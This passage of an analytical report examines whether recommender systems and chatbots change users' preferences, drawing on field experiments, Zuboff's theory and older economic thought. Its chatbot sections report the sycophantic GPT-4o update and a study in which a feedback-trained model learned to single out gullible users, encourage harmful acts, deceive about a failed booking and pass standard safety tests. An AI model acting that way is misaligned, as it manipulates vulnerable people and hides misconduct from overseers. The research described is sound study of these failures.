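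None of these studies shows what the same viewer would have watched by following only the recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tested this with automated accounts. Four accounts first watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the others followed a rule, such as always taking the top recommendation. The researchers repeated this for 125 histories from 2021 and 2022, most of them from people who watched far-right news. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had, and the difference was largest for the people who watched the most far-right news.

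This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not, on average, offering people more extreme videos than they chose for themselves. But the method treats a person's history as a record of preferences, and that record includes any effect of earlier recommendations. Suppose YouTube's recommendations in 2018 gave a man a taste for far-right videos. By 2022 he looks for them himself, so the account that replays his history watches more of them than the account that follows recommendations. Researchers using this method would correctly attribute the difference to his preferences in 2022, but they could not tell how he acquired those preferences.

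### Experiments with video recommendations

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed the recommendations themselves. They ran four experiments, with 8,883 people in total, on a site they built to resemble YouTube. In the first three, each person saw a starting video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more. Each time, a "balanced" system offered two videos from each side, while a "slanted" one offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. The average visit lasted 23 minutes, and the researchers measured people's views on the issue before and after.

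The slanted system raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by six percentage points and lowered it by twelve for conservatives. However, Liu and colleagues calculate that people choosing at random would have shifted by about twelve points, because the slanted system offered more videos from one side. The shift in viewing is therefore no evidence that anyone's tastes had changed.

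Views on the issues barely changed. The slanted system had a detectable effect on them in only one of the three experiments. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), it moved conservatives 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the whole sequence of videos and made some sequences increasingly extreme. Across all four experiments, they found no substantial effect on political attitudes, though they say that longer exposure, or exposure among especially susceptible people, might have one.

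*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) reports a month-long study of 2,142 frequent YouTube users. After a week of observation, a browser extension played videos from reliable, politically balanced news channels in a hidden tab for some of them for two weeks. YouTube recommended more news to these users, as if they had become interested in it. They watched more news, and the effect continued after the extension stopped. In another group, a banner about the benefits of following the news had no observable effect.

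The demand-side explanation doesn't easily account for this, because these users had done nothing to ask for more news. Over time, recommendations also affected viewing more strongly than viewing affected recommendations. But the result can be explained without a new taste for news. YouTube had a false record of what these people had watched, and they may have kept watching news because YouTube kept recommending it. The final survey found no effect on political participation, polarization or the accuracy of their beliefs.

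### Experiments with social media feeds

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with independent academics on several experiments during the 2020 US election. One of them, summarized in IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), replaced the algorithmic feed with one that put the newest posts first. People spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content there, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Other experiments reduced posts from like-minded sources or reshared posts. According to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, none of the three changes affected political attitudes. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, took the results as a sign that adjusting feeds has limited power to depolarize people.

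These experiments mostly took something away from people who were already using an algorithmic feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both turning the algorithm off and turning it on. In the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it.

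About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Switching them to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and made their views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. Of those who switched, 25.2% said the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching had no detectable effect on party allegiance, hostility towards the other party or life satisfaction.

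Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, although that part of the experiment had three times as many participants. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists, and people who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists. Someone who had used the algorithm for years would already follow such accounts and keep seeing their posts in the chronological feed after turning the algorithm off.

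This is the strongest evidence so far that a platform's own algorithm changes what its users think, but it is less clear that the algorithm changes what they want. A user who follows a new activist may have found someone who suits political tastes she already had. The combined measure mixes priorities, which are close to preferences, with beliefs about the news. The two groups of users had also chosen different feeds before the experiment. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not change the result, but the groups may differ in ways that nobody measured.

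The type of post may matter more than its political side. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's feed. Gauthier and colleagues report that this changed people's feelings towards the other party, whereas X's ordinary algorithm had not. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks this helps explain the mixed results of earlier experiments, since many had changed the politics of a feed rather than its hostility. The expert also cautions that the effects were short-term and that the experiment ran at the most heated point of the 2024 election.

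Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with users' stated preferences and found that the ranking also favoured hostile posts. They did not follow users long enough to show whether those posts changed what users wanted.

### A campaign to send people to bed

The experiment that comes closest to measuring whether users became easier to please tested bedtime reminders on a Chinese short-video app. The app asked 28 celebrities to record the reminders as short videos. For about a week in spring 2022, it gave these videos a small boost between 1 and 5 a.m. in the feeds of randomly chosen users, until each user had received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

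The campaign backfired, raising late-night use by almost 15% while it ran. Use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after it ended. The recommender also began showing the treated group more games, anime and sports. The categories that gained most tended to be those already common in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos. The researchers conclude that the reminders revealed an interest in entertainment that the system had underestimated. People had probably not just grown fonder of the app, because their viewing of live broadcasts, which the boosted feed does not control, did not change.

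However, treated users also played a larger share of the videos the app recommended. Users in the control group received about 17.5 games videos a day and played 6.5 of them, or 37%. In the eight weeks after the campaign, treated users received 6.8% more games videos than the control group and played 8.8% more, or about 38% of those they received. The researchers attribute such gains to better choices of video within each category, but a stronger taste for games would produce the same figures.

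The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. Late-night use nearly doubled among people who saw a reminder because of the boost, a remarkable result for one video of less than thirty seconds. Researchers should repeat the experiment before treating the result as typical.

### What null results can and can't rule out

Political attitudes usually stayed the same in these experiments, but recommenders could still change people slowly. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) lists short observation periods among the common limitations of field studies. Liu and colleagues could reliably detect shifts of between 0.02 and 0.04 on their scale from 0 to 1. They would miss a shift of 0.001 per visit, which would add up to 0.1 over a hundred visits if none of it faded. They reply that 23 minutes of exposure is long for research on persuasion. The median in comparable experiments was 101 seconds,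 and many of those found strong effects. This is a good answer to the claim that a few slanted videos can radicalize a typical viewer, but a weaker one to concerns about years of recommendations.

The algorithm may also have changed participants before the experiment began. This could hide an effect, as on X, where an experiment that only switched the algorithm off would have found none. New users would make better subjects, but they are harder to recruit.

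Some effects might reach everyone, in both the treatment and control groups. If a feed rewards angry headlines, newspapers may write more of them, and people in both groups will read those newspapers. The groups could then end up with identical views even if the algorithm had changed everyone's. Recommenders that learn from all users together can spread effects in a similar way. On the Chinese app, the treated users' clicks may have altered what the control group saw, so the researchers regard their estimates as lower bounds.

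Experiments that take people off a platform avoid some of these problems, because they remove the accounts people follow as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. But people who leave Facebook also lose their friends' posts and much of their news, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from the algorithm.

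A real effect could escape detection in any of these ways, but that is not evidence that one exists. Small effects may fade between visits instead of adding up, and people who have used a platform for ten years may hold the views they would have held anyway. Anyone who blames every null result on a short experiment or the wrong participants is not letting evidence count against the worry. The null results do count against its strongest version, in which recommendations quickly make ordinary viewers more extreme.

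A better response is to test the explanations. If the effect builds slowly, the gap between treatment and control groups should widen with time. If past use is hiding the effect, new users should change more than long-time users. If the effect spreads through networks, researchers should find a larger one when they assign whole towns or groups of friends to different feeds than when they assign individuals. So far, the result on X offers some support for the explanation based on past use.

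### Which of the three claims the evidence supports

The first claim, that recommendations influence users, is well supported for behaviour. In nearly every experiment, changing the recommender changed what people watched, whom they followed or how long they stayed. There is some evidence that recommendations influence political opinions, mainly from studies of X. The evidence that they influence tastes is indirect, because none of these studies compared what people would choose if they had the same information about every option.

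There is less evidence that platforms have an incentive to change users' preferences. X's algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved people to the right, but nobody showed that the political shift caused the extra engagement. People may have used X more because the algorithm chose more engaging posts, with the shift as a side effect. In Facebook's experiment with borderline nudity, people interacted more when the platform showed them less of it, which is some evidence against such an incentive.

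These studies compare an algorithm with a chronological feed, or one mix of videos with another. They don't support learned exploitation, but they couldn't have ruled it out either, because none compares a recommender that benefits from changing its users with an otherwise similar one that doesn't. Russell's claim that recommenders on real platforms have learned to make people more extreme remains a hypothesis.

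### How to test for learned exploitation

A decisive experiment would need to randomly assign new users to at least three groups for a year or so. One group would get the platform's ordinary long-horizon recommender. Another would get a recommender with the same design and starting data, but trained on a score that excludes engagement gained by changing people's preferences. A third group, the baseline, would get a feed that doesn't adapt to them, such as a random selection. Each recommender should learn only from its own group. The two recommenders should predict immediate responses about equally well, so that a difference in accuracy can't explain the result.

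Every few months, all three groups would choose from the same set of unfamiliar items, outside the feed and with the same previews. This would measure their tastes while keeping their information roughly equal. Researchers would use a prediction model, left unchanged from the start, to test whether the first group's choices had become more predictable than the others'.

At the end, everyone would spend a month with the same recommender, which would start with no record of what they had watched, so any remaining difference between the groups would have to come from the people themselves. If the ordinary group also engaged more during that month than the baseline group, their changed tastes would have some value to the platform.

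The possible results would separate the three claims:

| What happened | Tastes differ between ordinary and baseline groups | Ordinary group engages more than baseline in the final month | Ordinary group's tastes shift further in the profitable direction than the no-credit group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system only learned about its users | No | No | No |
| It influenced them without gaining from it | Yes | No | No |
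| It gained from influence that it had not learned to seek | Yes | Yes | No |
| It learned to exploit its influence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The score that gives no credit for changed preferences is the hardest part to build. It depends on an estimate of how tastes would have developed anyway, and a bad estimate could make the two recommenders differ for some other reason. As a check, researchers could use the platform's records to see whether the ordinary recommender gave up immediate engagement to shift tastes profitably. For every recommendation, the records would need to include the items the system considered, its prediction for each and the item it chose.

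The researchers would also need a record of the company's A/B tests, including the versions it rejected and the measures it used, because testing a single model would not show whether those tests favour versions that change users' preferences. They could then repeat the selection with and without counting gains from changed preferences, and compare the versions chosen.

All this would take a lot of people. Suppose each person makes one choice between two equally popular items. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point between two groups, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each. Asking each person for several choices would reduce that number, and assigning whole groups of friends together would increase it. The half of the X experiment that found an effect had about 1,200 people in total.

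Outside researchers can rearrange a feed with a browser extension, but they can't retrain the platform's model or see the options it rejected. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that companies rarely permit studies of this kind because the findings could damage their reputation. Such experiments also raise an ethical problem, since they might change people for the worse. Liu and colleagues avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccines for similar reasons. A first test could use tastes in music or hobbies, where a lasting change would do less harm and researchers wouldn't have to separate what people enjoy from their political beliefs.

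## Business model or optimization pressure as the cause

Even if such an experiment showed that a platform's recommender had learned to change its users' tastes, people would still disagree about why. The business-model explanation is that preferences shift mainly because of how firms earn money, above all by selling attention to advertisers. The optimization-pressure explanation is that they shift because a system is optimizing any imperfect measure that changes in people's behaviour can raise, no matter who owns the system. Making Facebook charge its users might fix the problem if the first explanation is right, but might do very little if the second is.

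### Zuboff and the market in predictions

Shoshana Zuboff gives the fullest version of the business-model explanation in her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). In a shorter essay, *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, she traces the problem to Google in 2001. Until then, Google had used its records of people's searches only to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash, investors wanted profits, and Google began using the records to match advertisements to people. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Zuboff argues that Google and its imitators now collect far more data than their services need, turn it into predictions of what people will do, and sell those predictions to other businesses.

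Firms competing to sell better predictions first gather more data, then more kinds of data, from homes, cars and voices. Eventually they learn that the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. Zuboff's examples include the game Pokémon Go, which led players to restaurants and shops that had paid to take part. She told The Intercept (2019) that firms intervene in people's lives to steer them towards the outcomes the firms want to guarantee to their customers.

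In Zuboff's account, the software has no tendencies of its own. "The economic orientation is the puppet master; technology is the puppet", she writes. When Google's chief executive said in 2009 that search engines keep people's search histories for some time, she objected that companies, not search engines, keep the histories, because they profit from them. Her theory also explains why firms would keep looking for ways to influence people after any one method failed.

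Zuboff's theory is about behaviour more than preferences. She calls the new kind of power "radically indifferent to our meanings and motives". A Pokémon player who buys a burger because the game brought her to the restaurant has done what the restaurant paid for, but her taste for burgers may not have changed. Some of Zuboff's best evidence also comes from people who build the tools. For instance, the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain said the technology can make people do things, even if it works on only 5% of them. That may be true, but people who build such tools have a reason to believe they work.

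### Two objections to Zuboff

In *Capitalism's New Clothes*, the writer Evgeny Morozov (2019) thinks Zuboff has blamed too small a part of the economy. He quotes her remark that asking Google to protect privacy is like asking a giraffe to shorten its neck. In his view, she explains why firms that live on advertising collect ever more data, but not how the digital economy as a whole produces value. Without that explanation, he says, nobody can judge whether surveillance capitalism is worse than the alternatives. He imagines a choice between expensive, secure health care from Apple and free, insecure health care from Google. By Zuboff's reasoning, Apple is the better choice, and Morozov asks why pressure applied through prices should be less objectionable than pressure applied through data.

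If Morozov is right, charging users would change the pressure on them without removing it. Google's Nest thermostat, one of Zuboff's own examples, supports this. People pay for it, yet it still collects data about their homes. Two London scholars calculated that a buyer would have to review nearly a thousand contracts to know what might happen to that data.

The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow doubts that the influence is as strong as Zuboff says. In a summary of his reply to her, published by Boing Boing (2020), he rejects the idea that big technology companies built a "mind-control ray to sell us fidget spinners". He blames monopoly instead. If the dominant search engine gives a wrong answer, people believe it because they all use the same one. A monopolist can also lock customers into its devices and write the rules meant to restrain it. Doctorow adds that a monopolist's customers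 are still its product even when they pay.

The field experiments mostly support Doctorow's scepticism, since they found little or no effect on political attitudes. But his own explanation, market dominance, works better for beliefs than for tastes. It explains why people accept a wrong answer, but not why a year of watching woodworking videos would make someone fond of woodworking.

Doctorow and Harris also disagree about competition. Doctorow wants governments to break up monopolies. Harris complained in 2020 that YouTube was in a race with TikTok, which starts playing a video the moment someone opens the app. Competition may reduce each company's power over its users while giving every company a stronger reason to capture attention.

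### The case for charging users

Harris would change who pays for social media. He suggested to Wiblin that Congress could require every platform above a certain size to replace targeted advertising with subscriptions, with a subsidized basic version for people who can't afford to subscribe.

Wiblin put Facebook's income at perhaps 10 or 20 cents for each hour an American user spends there. At 20 cents, someone who spends 50 minutes a day brings in about $5 a month. If she cuts back to five minutes, a company funded by advertising sees that income fall by 90%, to 50 cents. A company that charges her $100 a year for a subscription loses nothing when she cuts back, provided she renews.

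Wiblin doubted that companies would switch by choice. He argued that the people most willing to pay are also the ones advertisers value most, and that Facebook would be unlikely to redesign itself for the 10% who subscribed. Harris agreed that this was a problem and compared a subscription product to organic food, which he put at about 3% of the food market, so he thought government would have to push companies to switch.

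A subscription removes the reward for wasting a user's time, but it leaves a harder problem, because the company still gains from any change that makes her less likely to leave. Suppose a subscription costs $100 a year, and 80% of users like the woman in the earlier examples renew each year. If a taste for woodworking videos would raise that to 90%, because this service has the best ones, then giving her the taste is worth $10 a year. The company gains the same amount whether she loves the service or has merely come to depend on it.

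Harris also suggested that governments could pay platforms to bring about good outcomes, such as more action on climate change. Zuboff should find this alarming, because the platform would still be selling changes in its users' behaviour, but to a different customer. Wiblin said that government involvement in how people spend their time gave him "the creeps".

### The case for optimization pressure

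According to the optimization-pressure explanation, any system that can raise its score by changing people has an incentive to do so, whether or not it has customers. It could belong to a company, a charity or a government. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that steers people into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already put in so many hours, even if they no longer enjoy it. This can happen without any designer intending it, if the system learns in training that recommending such series increases watch time.

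Carroll and colleagues add that, as in the theory of performative power, the incentive depends on how easily a system can change people. A chatbot can choose its words for each person, so it should be a greater worry than a video queue, whatever either costs.

This explanation is also incomplete, because it applies to any imperfect measure, from hours watched to the number of patients who say they feel better, and doesn't explain which measure an organization will choose or how hard it will try to raise it.

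### Where the predictions differ

The two explanations agree about Facebook, so evidence from Facebook can't decide between them. They disagree about systems that have only one of the suspected causes:

| System | Business-model prediction | Optimization-pressure prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Sells advertising and learns from users' responses, like Facebook's feed | Preferences shift | Preferences shift |
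| Sells advertising but doesn't learn, like a feed of the newest posts | Preferences shift | Little or no shift |
| Learns but sells no advertising, like a purely subscription-funded recommender | Little or no shift | Preferences shift |
| Does neither, like a library catalogue | Little or no shift | Little or no shift |

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X compares the first two rows, because X sold advertising beside both feeds. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one changed their political opinions, so the algorithm mattered even though the business model stayed the same. Zuboff could fairly reply that X built the algorithm to hold the attention it sells.

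Real subscription recommenders rarely fit neatly into the third row, even though they should belong there. Spotify earns most of its money from subscriptions, but the recommender its engineers tested in *Impatient Bandits* was built to maximize listening time. It recommended podcasts, which can carry advertisements even for paying listeners. Netflix's chief executive said in 2017 that the service was competing with sleep, though it had no advertising until 2022. Subscription firms probably watch viewing time because people who stop watching tend to cancel.

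A firm that charges its users may end up optimizing much the same measure as one that doesn't. This weakens the prediction that subscriptions will stop algorithms from changing what users want, but it doesn't refute it, because a firm's choice of measure isn't evidence that its users' tastes have changed.

MovieLens, a non-profit recommender that belongs to a university, has no advertisers, yet the predictions it displayed changed people's ratings, and it learns from those ratings. A feedback loop therefore doesn't need a profit motive. But the researchers had skewed the predictions themselves, so the result doesn't show that the system had an incentive to change anyone. A public broadcaster could have such an incentive if it trained its recommender on viewing time because it wanted to show that the public uses the service it pays for.

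A cleaner test would randomly assign new users of one service to an advertiser-funded or a user-funded version. The company would choose targets for each version separately and train each only on its own users' data. If tastes shifted equally in both, advertising would be hard to blame.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Chatbots provide the best evidence from the third row. ChatGPT carried no advertising when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the chatbot also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

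OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning, with rewards from several sources. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes, which had each looked useful separately, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. In an A/B test, users liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the A/B results and released it.

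Users' approval thus favoured the flattering model both in training and in the A/B test, with no advertiser involved. This is strong evidence that this kind of failure does not require advertising. OpenAI still had a commercial interest in pleasing users, since they might subscribe, and its A/B tests also measure usage. But a charity that trained a chatbot on feedback from the same buttons could have made the same mistake.

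The episode is much weaker evidence that optimization changes what people want. Most people enjoyed being agreed with long before April 2025, so training could reward flattery without changing their tastes. It resembles the clickbait case, in which a system gains at first and loses later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it would also reward a chatbot for making people easier to satisfy.

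### What flattery does to people

Flattery can change the people who receive it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models approved of what users had done 49% more often than other people did. Their 2025 preprint shows the same tendency in models from companies with very different businesses, including Anthropic, which sold no advertising, and Meta, which relied on it for its income. The researchers picked 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all cases in which the forum's users had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models' answers were that the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

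In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers made the chatbot sycophantic for some participants but not for others. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

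The experiment is unusual because it measures influence and a possible reward for it in the same people. A company that trained on ratings or return visits would favour the version that left people surer of themselves and less ready to apologize. But the flattery may have caused both results separately. To show that the change itself was profitable, researchers would have to find that, among people who received equally flattering answers, those whose views moved most came back more often.

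The experiment has other limits. It compared two chatbots, so part of the gap may have come from the less flattering one talking people out of their views. "Dependence" means an intention that people reported after one conversation, which is much weaker than needing the chatbot.

Sycophancy is widespread among chatbots, which suggests a common cause in how companies train them. That cause may not be user feedback, since models also learn from human writing, which contains plenty of flattery.

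### Simulated users with no company behind them

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of feedback by using a simulation with no advertisers, subscriptions or shareholders. They started with a small language model already trained to behave safely, then repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

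In one setting, users discussed problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them. The researchers then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from the conversation and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when nothing in the conversation described the gameable users as gullible.

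A company might not notice its chatbot giving harmful encouragement only to gameable users. In a hypothetical example, such encouragement raises approval from 50% to 90% among the 2% of users who are gameable and lowers it from 80% to 20% among everyone else. Average approval is then 79.4% if the chatbot encourages nobody, 21.4% if it encourages everybody, and 80.2% if it encourages only the gameable users. Training can produce this 0.8-point gain because the chatbot can tell the users apart, but on the company's dashboard it would look like a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to distinguish the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users from the original.

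Most of this exploits weaknesses people already had. Another setting comes closer to showing a change in what users want. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Like the recommender that cultivates a taste for woodworking, it earned later rewards by first changing what the user did. The researchers admit that this setting is unrealistic. Leaving out the drawbacks may also have changed what users believed about smoking more than what they wanted.

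Williams and colleagues blame imperfect feedback, not their training method. They saw similar results in early experiments with a second method, and also with larger models. Their work is the clearest demonstration that optimization alone can produce targeted manipulation, but it involved no real users and doesn't explain why anyone would train a chatbot on user feedback. The researchers give business reasons for that, noting that the feedback is free and that companies benefit commercially from satisfied users.

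### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

ChatGPT has since moved towards the first row of the table. OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026, and by the end of August they were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the total at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) reports that only the Free and Go plans carry advertisements, not Plus, Pro or Enterprise. The rollout is still partial, and an estimate in Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* is that 43% of eligible American users were seeing advertisements.

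OpenAI promises that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and says it optimizes those answers for helpfulness. According to Search Engine Journal, the company also won't show advertisements in conversations about health, mental health or politics, or to users it identifies as under 18. These rules address the most obvious danger, that an advertiser might buy a favourable answer, but the company still has an interest in longer and more frequent conversations because they give it more chances to show advertisements.

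Zuboff's theory predicts further pressure. Digiday reports that in most campaigns advertisers now pay per click or use bidding aimed at outcomes such as purchases, so they are increasingly paying for what people do. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) reports that OpenAI is exploring "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT, and the company is already testing agents sponsored by businesses. Advertisements will be harder to keep separate from answers as they come closer to being part of the conversation.

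Researchers could also use the rollout to test the two explanations. If advertising causes the problem, answers on the Free and Go plans should become more flattering, or harder to stop reading, than answers on the paid plans without advertisements. If user feedback causes it, answers should change this way on every plan. Researchers would have to send identical questions to the same model on each plan, because people who pay differ from people who don't. If OpenAI trains one model on everyone's responses, advertising could change the answers on every plan, so finding no difference between plans would not rule it out.

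### Choosing the measure and raising it

The two explanations are compatible. A business model can influence which measure a company chooses, and the optimizer then finds ways to raise it, including some nobody intended. Harris now gives both explanations. In his 2026 interview on The Great Simplification, he called social media misaligned and blamed the "engagement business model" that drove it.

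This combined view fits the evidence better than either explanation alone. It accounts for the form each failure takes. Chaslot's team at YouTube worked to increase watch time, and critics complained that the site kept people watching. OpenAI rewarded responses that got a thumbs-up, and its model flattered users. If the view is right, subscriptions should make endless scrolling less valuable to companies and preventing cancellations more valuable.

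Clicks and thumbs-ups are popular partly because they are free to collect and arrive quickly, so even a public library building a recommender might start with them. The business model probably matters more after the measure is chosen. A company that earns more whenever the measure rises has a reason to hire engineers to raise it further and to doubt anyone who says something seems wrong.

The combined view could also become too easy to defend, since almost any harm can be explained by some mixture of money and optimization. It would count against the view if systems that optimize very different measures changed people in the same way, because the measure would then explain little. It would also count against it if preference shifts usually lowered the measure, as some might, judging by Facebook's experiment with borderline nudity.

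### Remedies, and which ones the law pursues

If advertising is the main cause, the remedies are to ban it, tax it, or have users pay for the services instead. Harris pointed out that Apple was about to make apps ask permission before tracking people. He expected nearly everyone to refuse, and thought this would act much like a carbon tax, cutting the profits of personalized advertising by about 30%. Doctorow would also break up monopolies.

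If optimization is the main cause, engineers have to change what the system learns from. They could stop rewarding the system for changing users' preferences, use a better measure than clicks, or stop training on users' approval in sensitive conversations. These remedies have had mixed results. When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, a chatbot that had learned to lie about a failed flight booking learned instead to talk people out of the trip. Adding safety examples, until they made up as much as three quarters of the training data, improved scores on safety tests but did little to stop harmful encouragement. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. This lets human judgment override the measure, but only if people notice the problem, and a chatbot that misbehaves with 2% of users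 would be easy to miss.

On the combined view, neither set of remedies is enough on its own. A subscription company could still optimize for dependence, and a company whose income depends on watch time has little reason to keep a recommender that reduces watch time.

Current law restricts both the business model and the optimizer. The European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act restricts the business model by forbidding platforms to use profiles of children to target advertisements at them. It restricts the optimizer by requiring the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, citing its personalized recommender, autoplay and endless scrolling. A 2024 California law requires a parent's consent before a platform gives a child a feed based on the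 child's personal data, whether or not the platform makes its money from advertising. The EU's AI Act addresses the effect on users directly by prohibiting AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm.

American lawsuits over addictive design mostly target product features. In 2023 a federal judge in California allowed claims on behalf of young users over features such as weak parental controls and accounts that are hard to delete, but dismissed claims about algorithms that promote engagement, because a law known as Section 230 shields websites from liability for publishing other people's content. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their apps since childhood.

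Damages give a company a reason to prevent harm without anyone having to decide whether advertising or optimization caused it. But these cases are about injuries such as compulsive use and depression. A user who is content with her changed tastes would struggle to show an injury, even if the recommender had changed them because that raised its score.

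## How independent the discoveries were

Zuboff and Russell both warn that software is changing the people who use it, though Zuboff blames a market and Russell blames a badly chosen objective. They may have come to this view separately, one may have learned it from the other, or both may have taken it from older books or current news.

How independent a discovery was can differ for the idea, the reasons behind it and the evidence. Ashton and Franklin clearly got the idea for *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (2022) from Russell. Their slide titled "Genesis of Paper" quotes his sentence about the algorithm learning to modify the user's mind. But they added evidence from psychology that Russell had not used. In one 2012 experiment, people stated their preferences, the experimenters secretly changed the record, and the people often altered their views to match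 it.

A group's claim is independent in origin if the group didn't get the idea from anyone else covered in this report. Its argument is independent if its reasons hold without the other group's, and its evidence is independent if it comes from different observations. Ashton and Franklin borrowed the idea but had independent evidence.

### Older theories of manufactured wants

The clearest shared predecessor is the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener warned that if people can't interfere with a machine once it is running, they should be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls this article a rare exception to the view that all technological progress was good. He also cites Wiener's books of 1950 and 1964.

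Lanier also drew on Wiener. In a 2018 TED talk, he recalled Wiener imagining a society in which everyone carries a device that collects data about them and gives them feedback, modifying the whole population's behaviour. Lanier took from Wiener this concern about feedback changing people, whereas Russell took the concern about machines being given a badly chosen purpose. But Lanier's 1995 essay doesn't mention Wiener, so Wiener may have influenced the critics' argument only later.

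The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made the commercial version of the argument in *The Affluent Society* (1958). He held that in a rich country, production creates the wants it then satisfies, partly through advertising and partly because people copy their neighbours. He called this the dependence effect. If the effect is real, a purchase is poor evidence that the buyer needed the product. Tufekci's restaurant, which gives its customers a taste for sugar and then claims to serve what they want, is an example of the dependence effect.

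In 1961, Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith that people learn almost every want beyond food, shelter and sex from others. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, he wrote, but that doesn't make literature worthless. He added that a producer can try to influence what people want but can't determine it, because many others are trying to influence it too. Many of the arguments over whether a recommender manipulates its users or merely influences them were therefore available sixty years ago. But Galbraith's advertisers had no machine that could watch each customer respond and adjust the next offer within seconds.

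The philosopher Jon Elster described a different process in *Sour Grapes* (1983). A fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster called wants that shrink in this way adaptive preferences. Nobody has to profit from the change or even intend it, so Elster's fox is more like Lanier's computer user than Russell's.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already drawn on Elster's work when he wrote *Republic.com* (2001). Sunstein argued that freedom requires people to form their wants under decent conditions, as well as to get what they want. Someone who has no taste for opposing views because she has never met any is not free just because she gets the news she asked for. Sunstein was then mostly worried about people filtering the news for themselves, so the book discusses how what people read shapes what they want, but not an algorithm designed to raise a score.

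Neither Lanier's essay nor Russell's passage on recommenders cites Galbraith, Elster or Sunstein. Still, the idea that a supplier can shape the wants it serves had appeared in famous books by 1958, and a well-read person could have come across it almost anywhere.

### The critics' shared opponent

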